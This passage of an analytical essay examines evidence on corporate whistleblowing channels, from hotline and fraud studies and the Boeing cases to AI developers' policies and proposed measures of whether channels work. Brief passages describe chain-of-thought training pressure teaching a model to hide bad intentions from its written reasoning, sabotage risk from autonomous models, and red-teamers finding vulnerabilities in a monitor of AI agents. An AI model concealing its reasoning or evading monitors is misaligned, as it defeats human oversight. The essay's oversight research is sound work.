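Suppose hotlines have no effect, a company with management one standard deviation better has 12 percent fewer lawsuits, and the correlation between management quality and hotline use is one third. The regression would still associate hotline use with a 4 percent reduction in lawsuits (12 × ⅓), which is almost exactly the one-year result. These numbers are invented, but neither is far-fetched, so fairly ordinary differences in management quality could produce the whole association.

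Reporting rates also vary by industry and year. According to NAVEX Global, the computer industry had 5.55 reports per 1,000 employees and utilities had 26.01, and the overall rate rose from 5.83 to 15.74 between 2004 and 2016. A fair comparison has to be between companies in the same industry at the same time, because a difference in lawsuits may otherwise reflect only what each industry tends to get sued for.

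Even if the effect is real, it may not come from companies fixing problems. The lawsuits in the data ranged from sexual harassment to accounting fraud. A company that hears about harassment early can discipline the harasser or pay the victim to leave quietly, and either may prevent a lawsuit. NAVEX Global nevertheless concludes that "more internal reporting activity is always better". The regression can't support "always", since it gives an average across companies. It also compares companies with busy hotlines to companies with quiet ones, not to companies without a hotline.

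### Who uncovers fraud

Studies of fraud measure something simpler, which is how each case was discovered. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest report from an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, the same share as in the 2024 edition, compared with 15 percent for internal audit and 13 percent for management review. Employees sent 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24 percent of the cases (0.43 × 0.55). Customers, suppliers and anonymous sources sent most of the rest.

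*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined publicly exposed frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 19 percent of them, ahead of industry regulators (16 percent), the media and auditors (14 percent each) and the SEC (6 percent). People whose job included finding fraud discovered only 35 percent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

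Employees' share is surprisingly similar in the two studies, given how different their cases are. A typical fraud in ACFE's data cost $104,000, and an accountant could have dealt with it without it reaching the newspapers. Dyck and colleagues could study only scandals that became public. If an employee reported a fraud internally and the company stopped it in time, it would probably be missing from their data, so the data are weak evidence of how often internal channels succeed. In their 2009 version, Dyck and colleagues also found that access to information and monetary rewards significantly affected who became a whistleblower. Insiders at an AI developer certainly have the information, and outsiders have much less of it than a company's auditors do, so employees' share of discoveries might be higher there, though nobody has measured it.

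Tips also tend to arrive late. In ACFE's data, frauds uncovered by tips had typically lasted 12 months, compared with six for those caught by surveillance or monitoring. A company can bear the expense of a year of padded invoices, but a report that arrives a year after a biological-weapons test should have been run is useful mainly for investigating what went wrong.

ACFE also compares organisations with and without a formal reporting channel. Frauds at those with one had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at those without. Some or all of the difference may come from other controls, which organisations with a channel probably also have. A channel can also lower the median loss just by uncovering small frauds that would otherwise be missed. Suppose a company without a hotline discovers three frauds, of $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000.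 Its median loss is $150,000. With a hotline, it would discover the same three at the same time and with the same losses, plus two more of $20,000 and $30,000. Its median loss would fall to $100,000, although the hotline didn't reduce the losses from the three larger frauds.

The examiners choose which cases to submit, and ACFE acknowledges that the cases do not represent all occupational fraud. But the cases describe particular investigations, which makes them much stronger evidence than surveys that ask companies how useful their own channels are. Welch and Stubben quote a former compliance officer at Danaher and Siemens who called hotlines the "single greatest source for uncovering problems" where he had worked. He may well be right, but a compliance officer sees the problems that reached the hotline and not the ones that stayed in a laboratory or a meeting room. A survey of a thousand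 compliance officers would miss the same problems, and most of the respondents would have budgets that depend on the channel.

### What a change in the law could show

The ideal way to test whether channels *cause* fewer failures would be to give a channel to a random half of a group of companies. The next best way is to study a law that forces some companies to set one up while similar companies carry on as before. Researchers can then subtract one group's change in failures from the other's, as in the comparison between reporters and their colleagues. This works only if failures in both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

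Researchers could do this in several ways in Europe. *Corporate whistleblowing systems in the digital era* (Rahmatdi, 2023) lists national laws adopted at different times. France adopted a law in December 2016 that requires companies with more than 50 employees to have a channel, while Germany's 2017 corporate governance code only recommended one. Latvia and Lithuania followed in 2019, the year the EU adopted its directive. A researcher could compare France with Germany in 2018, or French companies that have 45 employees with those that have 55.

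Rahmatdi studied audit fees at European companies and found evidence that introducing a reporting system, especially a web-based one, may affect what auditors charge. Auditors charge more when they think a client is risky, so fees reflect their beliefs about a company rather than how much misconduct occurs there. Rahmatdi also notes that most studies based on company records concern external reporting in the United States. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, point out that American and European rules differ considerably on legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, so results from one region may not hold in the other.

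The directive is hard to use as an experiment because it requires channels and bans retaliation at the same time, so a study couldn't easily separate their effects. Many large companies already had hotlines, and others may have set one up early because they knew the law was coming. The European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU* reports that every member state had passed the necessary law by June 2024, so none can serve as a comparison for later years. The date of a law is also a poor guide to when anything changed inside companies. Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* describes progress on paper but problems in practice.

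A new channel that works will also bring hidden misconduct to light, so the number of known cases should rise at first even if misconduct is falling. Researchers therefore need an outcome measure that does not depend on the channel, such as accidents or defects that outsiders discover. But companies with about 50 employees, where the legal threshold allows the cleanest comparison, have few such accidents or defects.

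### When a concern arrives and nothing changes

These averages don't guarantee that a channel will work when it matters most. Transparency International's *Blowing the whistle for corporate success* cites the finding about fewer lawsuits, then describes a failure at General Motors. Courtland Kelley, a quality inspector, reported safety concerns to managers, and the company sidelined him. Other inspectors became afraid to speak. In 2014 General Motors was investigated over a defect blamed for 124 deaths, which employees had known about without acting. It paid more than $1.5 billion in fines and compensation. Fear may not have been the only reason employees stayed silent, but those who saw what happened to Kelley had little reason to expect better treatment if they reported a problem.

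In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether new flight-control software on the 737 MAX was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The software could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and the version that went into service relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that type of sensor set off the software on two aircraft. Both crashed, and 346 people died. A House of Representatives committee published the email in its 2020 report on the crashes.

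The engineer asked the right question almost three years before the first crash, in an ordinary technical discussion. AI developers also expect staff to raise most safety concerns in discussions like this. Hotline statistics would not have included the question. The colleagues who discussed it had the expertise to understand it, but the design still went ahead.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and recommended pausing production. Boeing continued production. Investigators did not attribute the crashes to the factory problems he described, so the case does not show that a pause would have saved anyone. But his warning reached an executive who could have ordered a pause, so the company did well on detection. Whether it failed at correction depends on whether the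 executive had good reasons for continuing. A record of the decision is therefore more useful than a record that the message arrived.

After the crashes, Boeing expanded anonymous reporting through its Speak Up channel. Congress ordered the FAA to convene a panel of outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other staff saw that culture very differently, and that employees doubted whether the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of the engineers who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, which made it harder for managers to interfere with them, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible.

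On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. Investigators found no record of the removal. This was partly a failure of detection, since an inspector can't check work that isn't in the paperwork. It also shows the limits of a channel that depends on someone realising there is something to report.

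That spring, Boeing said submissions to Speak Up had risen by more than 500 percent compared with 2023, and took this as a sign of progress. It may have been, but workers who had just seen news of the door plug failure were probably also looking harder for faults and more willing to report them. The percentage also doesn't show how many aircraft Boeing repaired as a result. A sixfold increase could even make Boeing worse at correcting faults for a while, if the number of people able to investigate stayed the same. Welch and Stubben suggest that directors who see a rise in reports should ask whether the compliance team has enough resources to investigate them, which at Boeing would include enough engineers.

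### Too few failures to count

The lawsuit findings may not apply to safety concerns at AI developers, though they are the best available evidence that channels do any good. Most hotline reports concern personnel and ordinary business conduct, and the lawsuits a company avoids may be about the same subjects. A developer could fit the pattern, with more harassment complaints and fewer harassment lawsuits, without acting on concerns about dangerous models.

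Researchers also could not repeat the study with serious AI failures as the outcome. Suppose a developer with a little-used channel has one such failure every five years on average, and heavier use reduces that rate by 6.9 percent, the study's figure for lawsuits over three years. A researcher would need about 16,000 years of company records in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. If a good channel halved the failure rate, the researcher would need about 235 years of records in each group. Six developers would take nearly 80 years to produce the total of 470.

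| | Failures a year, little-used channel | Failures a year, well-used channel | Company-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures, 6.9% fewer | 0.2 | 0.186 | About 16,000 |
| Serious failures, half as many | 0.2 | 0.1 | About 235 |
| Minor failures, half as many | 20 | 10 | 2 to 3 |

The last row is more promising because the smaller failures that a look-back can use, such as broken safeguards, may happen often enough for a few years of records to reveal a large difference. Outsiders would have to count the failures, with the same effort at each developer, because a company with a good channel will find more of its own mistakes. The arithmetic also depends on failures being independent, but one weak safeguard can cause a dozen in a week.

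Minor failures are a useful guide to severe ones only if they have the same causes. Sometimes they do, since a team that rushes a small test may also rush a biological-weapons test. But an executive might approve an extra day to fix a minor bug and still refuse to delay a major launch by two weeks. Boeing's factory, for example, presumably corrected thousands of small faults while the 737 MAX relied on a single sensor.

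## What is known so far about the channels at AI developers?

Boeing at least published a figure for its channel, even if a 500 percent rise in submissions is hard to interpret. AI developers have published less. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges them to be more open, AIWI sorts developers by what they disclose:

- Level 0: the company states that it has a whistleblowing policy.
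- Level 1: it publishes the policy, including who can report, what they can report and how the company investigates.
- Level 2: it publishes effectiveness data, such as the number of reports and their outcomes, retaliation complaints, the share of reporters who have left, and whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

The levels describe only openness, so a company could reach level 2 with figures that show widespread retaliation. AIWI's table covers six developers and puts only OpenAI at level 1 and none at level 2. The table is out of date, because in December 2025 AIWI described Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish a policy, though a partial one.

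The Future of Life Institute reached the same result in its AI Safety Index, which scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. One of them is whether the company regularly measures how well its channel works. All eight companies scored 0 on this criterion in November 2025, and so did all nine in the 2026 edition, which added Mistral.

| Developer | Published policy | Average score, November 2025 | Average score, 2026 | Effectiveness metrics, 2026 |
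|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for RSP violations | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Meta | Only for harassment | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The zeros are good evidence that these companies publish nothing about results, but weaker evidence that they measure nothing, because the institute gives a 0 wherever it has no information. Its company survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing, but none covers how many reports a company received or whether it tracks what happens to them. Anthropic scored 0 even though it has promised to monitor its channel and update its board every quarter.

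The average scores are less reliable. OpenAI's score for two-way anonymous reporting fell from 10 to 0 between the two editions, although its current policy lets investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters. Meta's score for AI-specific provisions rose from 0 to 8, but Meta told the institute it was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks. Google has no public policy but has the second-highest average, because the index also counts companies' own survey answers. By contrast, AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that ranked Google among the bottom three.

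AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares what seven developers disclose and finds wide differences in the channels' scope, protection from retaliation and independence of reviews.

Other industries show that companies can publish results. According to the institute, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens release whistleblowing statistics every year, and AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published some. AIWI argues that companies that don't measure their channels probably don't take them seriously. That may be too harsh on a company with a year-old channel that has received two reports, but it is a fair challenge to Google or Meta.

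### Anthropic's answer to METR

The closest thing to a usage figure from any developer is Anthropic's statement that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acting on its own does something that later contributes to a catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review a report on this risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic made the statement when METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

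This covers only one subject and one kind of report, so it leaves out biological weapons, informal questions, and concerns about weak tests that broke no rule. If a developer receives only about two safety reports a year, a count of zero on such a narrow subject is also unsurprising.

METR's review also describes a problem that apparently produced no such report. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This kind of pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where people might notice them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

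Perhaps nobody at Anthropic had noticed the mistake, or somebody had noticed and mentioned it to a colleague, or had noticed but didn't think it counted as noncompliance. A look-back could show which of these happened.

As of late May 2026, Anthropic's public log of changes to the RSP contained no count of noncompliance reports. It listed shortfalls that Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. One set of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, a problem similar to the engineer's complaint about the weak test. Anthropic had already disclosed these limitations in an internal report. It judged that the risk was small and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically. The log contained no information on whether a concern from staff played any part.

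More serious failures have since come to light. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons misuse were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A retrospective review would start with those contractors. Any of them who saw the model answer a question it should have refused could have noticed the problem, but may not have known that a filter was missing or where to report it.

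After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident could happen. A follow-up letter lists this among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered.

### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI developers, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's channel. Its research also suggests that some employees think a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel is a trap. One former insider said their company automatically told managers when someone took whistleblowing training. Another insider said in an anonymous survey that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures.

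AIWI's page doesn't say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how it found them, so readers can't convert "a large share" into a rate. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may not be typical employees. Suppose 100 of a company's 2,000 staff (5 percent) have never heard of its channel. If they are ten times as likely as their colleagues to volunteer for an interview, they will make up about 34 percent of the people interviewed. The sample could also understate the problem, since the most frightened employees may not talk to anyone.

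*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) relied on a similarly small group. Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Five people can't represent the whole company, but rapid growth is a good reason to check whether new staff know where to report concerns. A company could do this with little effort by asking 100 randomly chosen employees where they would take a concern about a skipped test. It could settle the claim about training even faster by checking who receives the attendance list.

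### Disputes that became public

Public disputes provide more detail, because both sides usually describe what happened.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The news site Vox, which revealed the terms, reported that some employees had questioned them as they left and that OpenAI had warned them that refusing to sign could affect their equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Although some staff had already objected internally, OpenAI dropped the terms only after the press coverage. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it now has non-disparagement terms only in specific cases where both sides have agreed to them, and that its confidentiality clauses don't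 restrict reports made internally or to regulators.

The old agreements also make the record before May 2024 hard to interpret. Former staff who could lose their equity by criticising OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet, so a lack of complaints in that period is not evidence that they were satisfied.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that its staff already had an anonymous hotline. By OpenAI's account, the hotline had opened only that April, so some of the former employees had probably never been able to use it. The letter doesn't describe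 how a company handled any particular report, so it is stronger evidence that the signatories distrusted the existing channels than that those channels had failed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, raised a concern internally about the company's security. He says he wrote a memo warning that the security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing the company's secrets, and sent it to board members after a security incident. He says HR gave him a warning for this, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a reason it dismissed him in April 2024 instead of warning him again. OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers. He says this was normal practice and that he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI has said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputes his description of its security.

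The two sides agree that he raised the concern and shared a document, but they disagree about motive. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar documents but had not written to the board.

Motive is also at issue in OpenAI's January 2026 dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, an allegation she has called false.

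Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, now Meta, complained internally about sexual harassment, not AI. Meta says it investigated at the time, found her allegations misleading and unfounded, and dismissed her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour. She says the dismissal was retaliation. When she published a memoir in 2025, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stopped her from promoting it or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta responds to critics by saying that she signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. That may be legally sound, but such agreements can keep one side of a dispute out of the public record.

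### Objections to the race itself

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a different kind of dispute. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, objected to how the whole industry was developing AI. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in an interview for *Scoop*. Mills also reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. Anthropic went public two months later, so this may have cost him a lot of money.

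Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially.

An internal channel can do little with an objection like Coxon's. If he had reported a specific shortcut someone took, an investigator could have checked it. But he objected to racing to build more capable models, which doesn't break the RSP and which a compliance team has no authority to stop. Nor was a channel needed to detect the problem, since a senior colleague agreed with him in public.

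David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Someone in that job can tell colleagues that a test is weak as part of the work, so counting the formal reports he filed would be a poor way to judge whether OpenAI listened to him.

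### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

It is tempting to conclude from these stories that the channels usually fail. But a failure rate needs two numbers:

failure rate = serious concerns the company mishandled ÷ all serious concerns staff raised

Public cases provide only part of the first number and none of the second. Two companies with the same number of public cases can have very different failure rates:

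| | Concerns raised | Mishandled | Share of mishandled concerns that become public | Public cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 200 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 5% |
| Company B | 40 | 20 | 10% | 2 | 50% |

A channel's successes rarely become public. If an engineer asks for a longer test and her company delays a launch by two weeks to run it, she has no reason to complain to a journalist, and the company may not want to publicize that the first test was weak.

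A case at Google is a rare exception, and the public knows about it only because the employee sued. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee in London, reported a manager's behaviour with clients, and Google later dismissed him for gross misconduct. She then lost her own job and claimed retaliation. Google said her redundancy was part of a normal restructuring, and an employment tribunal dismissed all three of her claims. If the tribunal was right, Google corrected the problem and did not punish her for reporting it.

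Companies with the worst conditions may have the fewest public cases. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which all scored between 0.0 and 0.5 for their policies. It found several cases at Google, which scored 5.6. Google has far more employees than these companies, and the English-language press watches it more closely. Staff elsewhere may have less protection if they talk to a reporter.

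A single well-documented case can disprove a company's claim that something never happens. It can also suggest what to look for, such as exit terms that discourage former staff from speaking out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside a developer could in principle see a channel's successes as well as its failures. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

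METR has been willing to criticise the companies that host its reviews. In an October review, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". However, in a review published in November, METR said Anthropic's redactions had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

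The work listed in METR's *Updates* for autumn 2026 mostly concerns models and technical safeguards. METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about misalignment and about AI that automates research. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities. None of these projects was meant to assess how a company handles concerns from its staff.

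An evaluator with the same access as an ordinary employee normally couldn't read the compliance team's case files. The evaluator would need separate permission, and some way to protect the people who reported. But an evaluator who can read internal discussions might see the many concerns staff raise there that never reach a case file.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic shows how an evaluator could also approach staff directly. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked the company to let employees see its answers. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. When the review came out, METR had managed to interview one person, who gave no sign of substantial inconsistencies.

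One interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 20 percent chance of reaching someone who knew, while ten would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Employees who volunteer when their employer asks aren't a random sample, so the freedom to contact others also matters. METR could use the same interviews to ask whether people had seen a serious problem in the past year and whom they had told.

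## Which set of measures would tell a working channel from a failing one?

A failing channel can produce ordinary statistics, so it is worth asking staff what they saw and whom they told. Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, each have 4,000 employees and each received 198 formal reports over three years, or 66 a year. Both substantiated 44 percent of the reports on which investigators reached a conclusion. At each company, 109 reports (55 percent) were anonymous. These figures all match NAVEX's medians for 2025, so a director who compared either company with the benchmark would see nothing unusual.

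Both companies then collect more evidence:

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reports per 100 employees per year | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Substantiation rate | 44% | 44% |
| Anonymous rate | 55% | 55% |
| Silence rate among staff who saw a serious safety problem | 12 of 80 (15%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Test reports that reached a qualified reviewer within a week | 34 of 36 (94%) | 19 of 36 (53%) |
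| Failures foreseen by staff where someone able to act had a warning in time | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Rejected reports that outside reviewers found to be correct | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Named reporters who left within two years | 18 of 89 (20%) | 36 of 89 (40%) |
| Similar colleagues who left over the same period | 18 of 89 (20%) | 18 of 89 (20%) |

At Alder, 68 of the 80 people who saw a serious problem told somebody able to act, while at Birch only 36 did. Most of those at Alder told a manager, who dealt with the problem without opening a case. The two companies' case systems look the same because most formal reports at both are about personnel matters, and the systems don't record Alder's conversations with managers or the problems that people at Birch didn't raise.

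Alder's channel does reasonably well on detection, correction and protection, while Birch's does badly on all three. Even at Alder, though, two foreseen failures went ahead without a warning reaching anyone who could have prevented them.

Chance could explain some of these gaps more easily than others. It is unlikely to explain the gap in silence rates, because even allowing for sampling error, Alder's rate is between about 9 and 24 percent and Birch's is between 44 and 65. The look-backs cover only ten failures at each company, but if the two channels were equally good, a gap this large would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The departures are weaker evidence, because most of the 89 reporters complained about something other than safety.

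Several weak pieces of evidence can still make a strong case together. If they are independent, the odds that a channel is failing are

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where each L is how many times more likely a result is at a failing channel than at a working one. Suppose a director begins with even odds on Birch, and each of the five additional results is only twice as likely at a failing channel. The odds become 32 to 1. If a botched reorganisation had both frightened staff into silence and driven reporters out, the survey and the departures should count as one piece of evidence, which would lower the odds to 16 to 1. A reorganisation wouldn't make one rejected report in three turn out to be correct, though. It helps that the five results come from different places.

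Most companies would get mixed results, which can help them decide what to fix. If test reports arrive promptly but half the people who witness a problem don't report it, a better web form won't help. If people do report problems but reviewers keep finding valid reports among the rejected ones, the company needs better investigators.

### What goes into each measure

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Source | How it can mislead |
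|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report rate | Formal reports in a year | Employees, in hundreds | Case system | More problems and more trust both raise it |
| Substantiation rate | Reports found wholly or partly correct | Reports that ended in a finding | Case system | Poor investigators may reject good reports |
| Anonymous rate | Reports without a name | All formal reports | Case system | Fear and a better web form both raise it |
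| Silence rate | People who saw a serious problem and told nobody able to act | People who saw one | Anonymous survey | The most frightened people may not answer |
| Test-report success | Test messages that reached a qualified person in time | Test messages sent | Sealed log kept by the tester | It doesn't show whether real employees would write |
| Look-back coverage | Foreseen failures where someone able to act had a warning in time | Confirmed failures that somebody on the staff had foreseen | Old messages, test notes and interviews | It leaves out failures that nobody has discovered |
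| Wrongly rejected reports | Rejected reports that reviewers find correct | Rejected reports re-examined | Random sample of closed cases | Reviewers may lack the same evidence as the first investigator |
| Timely concerns | Safety concerns that reached someone able to delay a decision before it was final | Safety concerns about pending decisions | Dated records | The person may have ignored the concern |
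| Excess departures | Reporters who left within two years | All named reporters, compared with similar colleagues | Personnel records | Unhappy people may be more likely to report and to leave |

Deleting old messages can raise look-back coverage by shrinking its denominator. Reviewers found old messages in which Birch staff had predicted ten of the failures. Two of those warnings had been reported, so Birch's coverage is 2 out of 10. If Birch automatically deleted chats after 90 days, and this removed the evidence for six of the eight unreported warnings, its coverage would rise to 2 out of 4. A company should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentage, and say how long it keeps messages.

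### What existing standards ask companies to measure

Companies can draw on ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), the international guideline on running a channel. Its clause on performance evaluation covers indicators, sources of information, internal audits and management reviews.

The International Chamber of Commerce is less specific. ICC (2022) encourages companies to publish "general statistics about Whistleblowing and key performance indicators", but doesn't list any. It also suggests periodic audits of effectiveness and independent oversight, "where possible". It advises companies to explain the difference between a report and information about an issue that managers should fix in the normal course of business. This advice fits AI developers badly, because an engineer's concern that a biological-weapons test was too weak could easily be treated as a routine issue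 and left out of the statistics.

Transparency International's guidance goes into far more detail. Its *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* has 130 questions that an organisation can use to assess its own channel. A companion guide, *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025), sets out 74 indicators: 34 on reports, 20 on retaliation complaints, 12 on awareness and trust, and eight on resources. Some would help to distinguish Birch from Alder. One counts the anonymous reporters whose identities became known, and separates those who chose to reveal themselves from those an investigator exposed. Another counts cases that led the company to fix a weakness in its policies or controls, whether or not anyone had broken a rule, so it could include the weak test. The survey questions on retaliation cover small harms, such as exclusion from meetings.

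Nowers and Terracol ask staff whether they *would* report wrongdoing, but the answers are a poor guide to whether staff have reported it. They want boards to hear about "missed whistleblowing cases", yet include no indicator for look-backs that would find such cases, or for test reports. They also suggest that a falling share of anonymous reports may indicate growing trust, but it could also have less hopeful explanations.

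Other lists have the same gap. PRI, a network of investors, suggests that boards look at the number of cases, how many are pending, how long they take, and what the company concluded and did. U4 describes an earlier set of indicators that adds staff awareness, compensation for whistleblowers and money recovered. Birch could match Alder on nearly all of these measures. Money recovered is a sensible measure for a fraud hotline but has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

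Prosecutors use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) when they decide whether to charge a company. They consider how effective its compliance programme was at the time of the offence and at the time of the decision. They follow no rigid formula, but mainly ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. As part of this, they ask whether the company tests its hotline, for example by following a report from start to finish, and whether it missed earlier complaints about the same misconduct. These last two questions are similar to test reports and look-backs.

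The 2024 revision also covers whether a company has the data to measure its programme's effectiveness, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *DOJ Updates Its Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance*. A March 2026 enforcement policy still calls for companies to analyse the root causes of misconduct, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains. But prosecutors ask these questions only when they suspect a crime, and a developer that releases a dangerous model after a weak test may not have committed one.

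### How many companies publish results

The best evidence on whether companies publish whistleblowing statistics is the Dutch study that AIWI cites, *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2024* (Sen, de Groot and colleagues, 2024). It assessed 70 companies in trade, industry, finance and energy for the Dutch branch of Transparency International. It found that 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports, compared with 35 percent in a similar study in 2019. About 67 percent compiled statistics to evaluate their channel, and 33 percent surveyed staff every year about whether they knew of it.

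Only 39 percent of the companies published outcomes internally. Some therefore told shareholders what happened to reports without making the same effort to tell employees, who have to decide whether to report a concern.

Only 29 companies answered the questionnaire. Sen and colleagues scored the other 41 from public documents, so they would have missed any staff survey that a company never mentioned publicly. The 54 percent figure is more reliable, because outsiders can check whether a company has published something. However, it covers any statistics on cases, so a company that published only the equivalent of the first three rows for Birch would count. Sen and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't mean the protection works in practice.

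The 2026 edition can't update these figures because it covers public authorities. But Schoen, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2026) report in *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2026* that most of the authorities improved their arrangements during the study, after seeing the recommendations. Outside scrutiny can evidently change a policy quite quickly, though changing how managers treat people probably takes longer.

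### Objections to publishing figures

Small counts can expose the people who reported. Nowers and Terracol recommend publishing ranges such as "none" or "1–3", and giving exact figures only above three or five. Ranges protect these people but reveal little about how many reports a developer typically receives. A developer would publish "1–3" in about 61 percent of years if it averaged one safety report a year, 72 percent if it averaged two, and 60 percent if it averaged three.

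Pooling several years works better, but the periods shouldn't overlap. If a company publishes a total of 10 for 2026–2030 and then 12 for 2027–2031, readers can work out that 2031 had two more reports than 2026. Anyone who knows that 2026 had none then knows that 2031 had two. Five years is a long time to wait to learn that a channel is failing, so an auditor could look at the details every year and publish a short opinion.

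Another objection is that people manipulate any figure that becomes a target. A manager whose bonus depends on receiving few reports can persuade staff to keep complaints informal, while one whose bonus depends on receiving many can log every question as a report. The better measures can be manipulated too. Birch could lower its silence rate by dropping weak tests from the list of problems in its survey. The company can make manipulation harder by not tying anyone's pay to the figures, fixing the definitions in advance, and having outsiders write the survey, send the test reports and choose which closed cases to re-examine.

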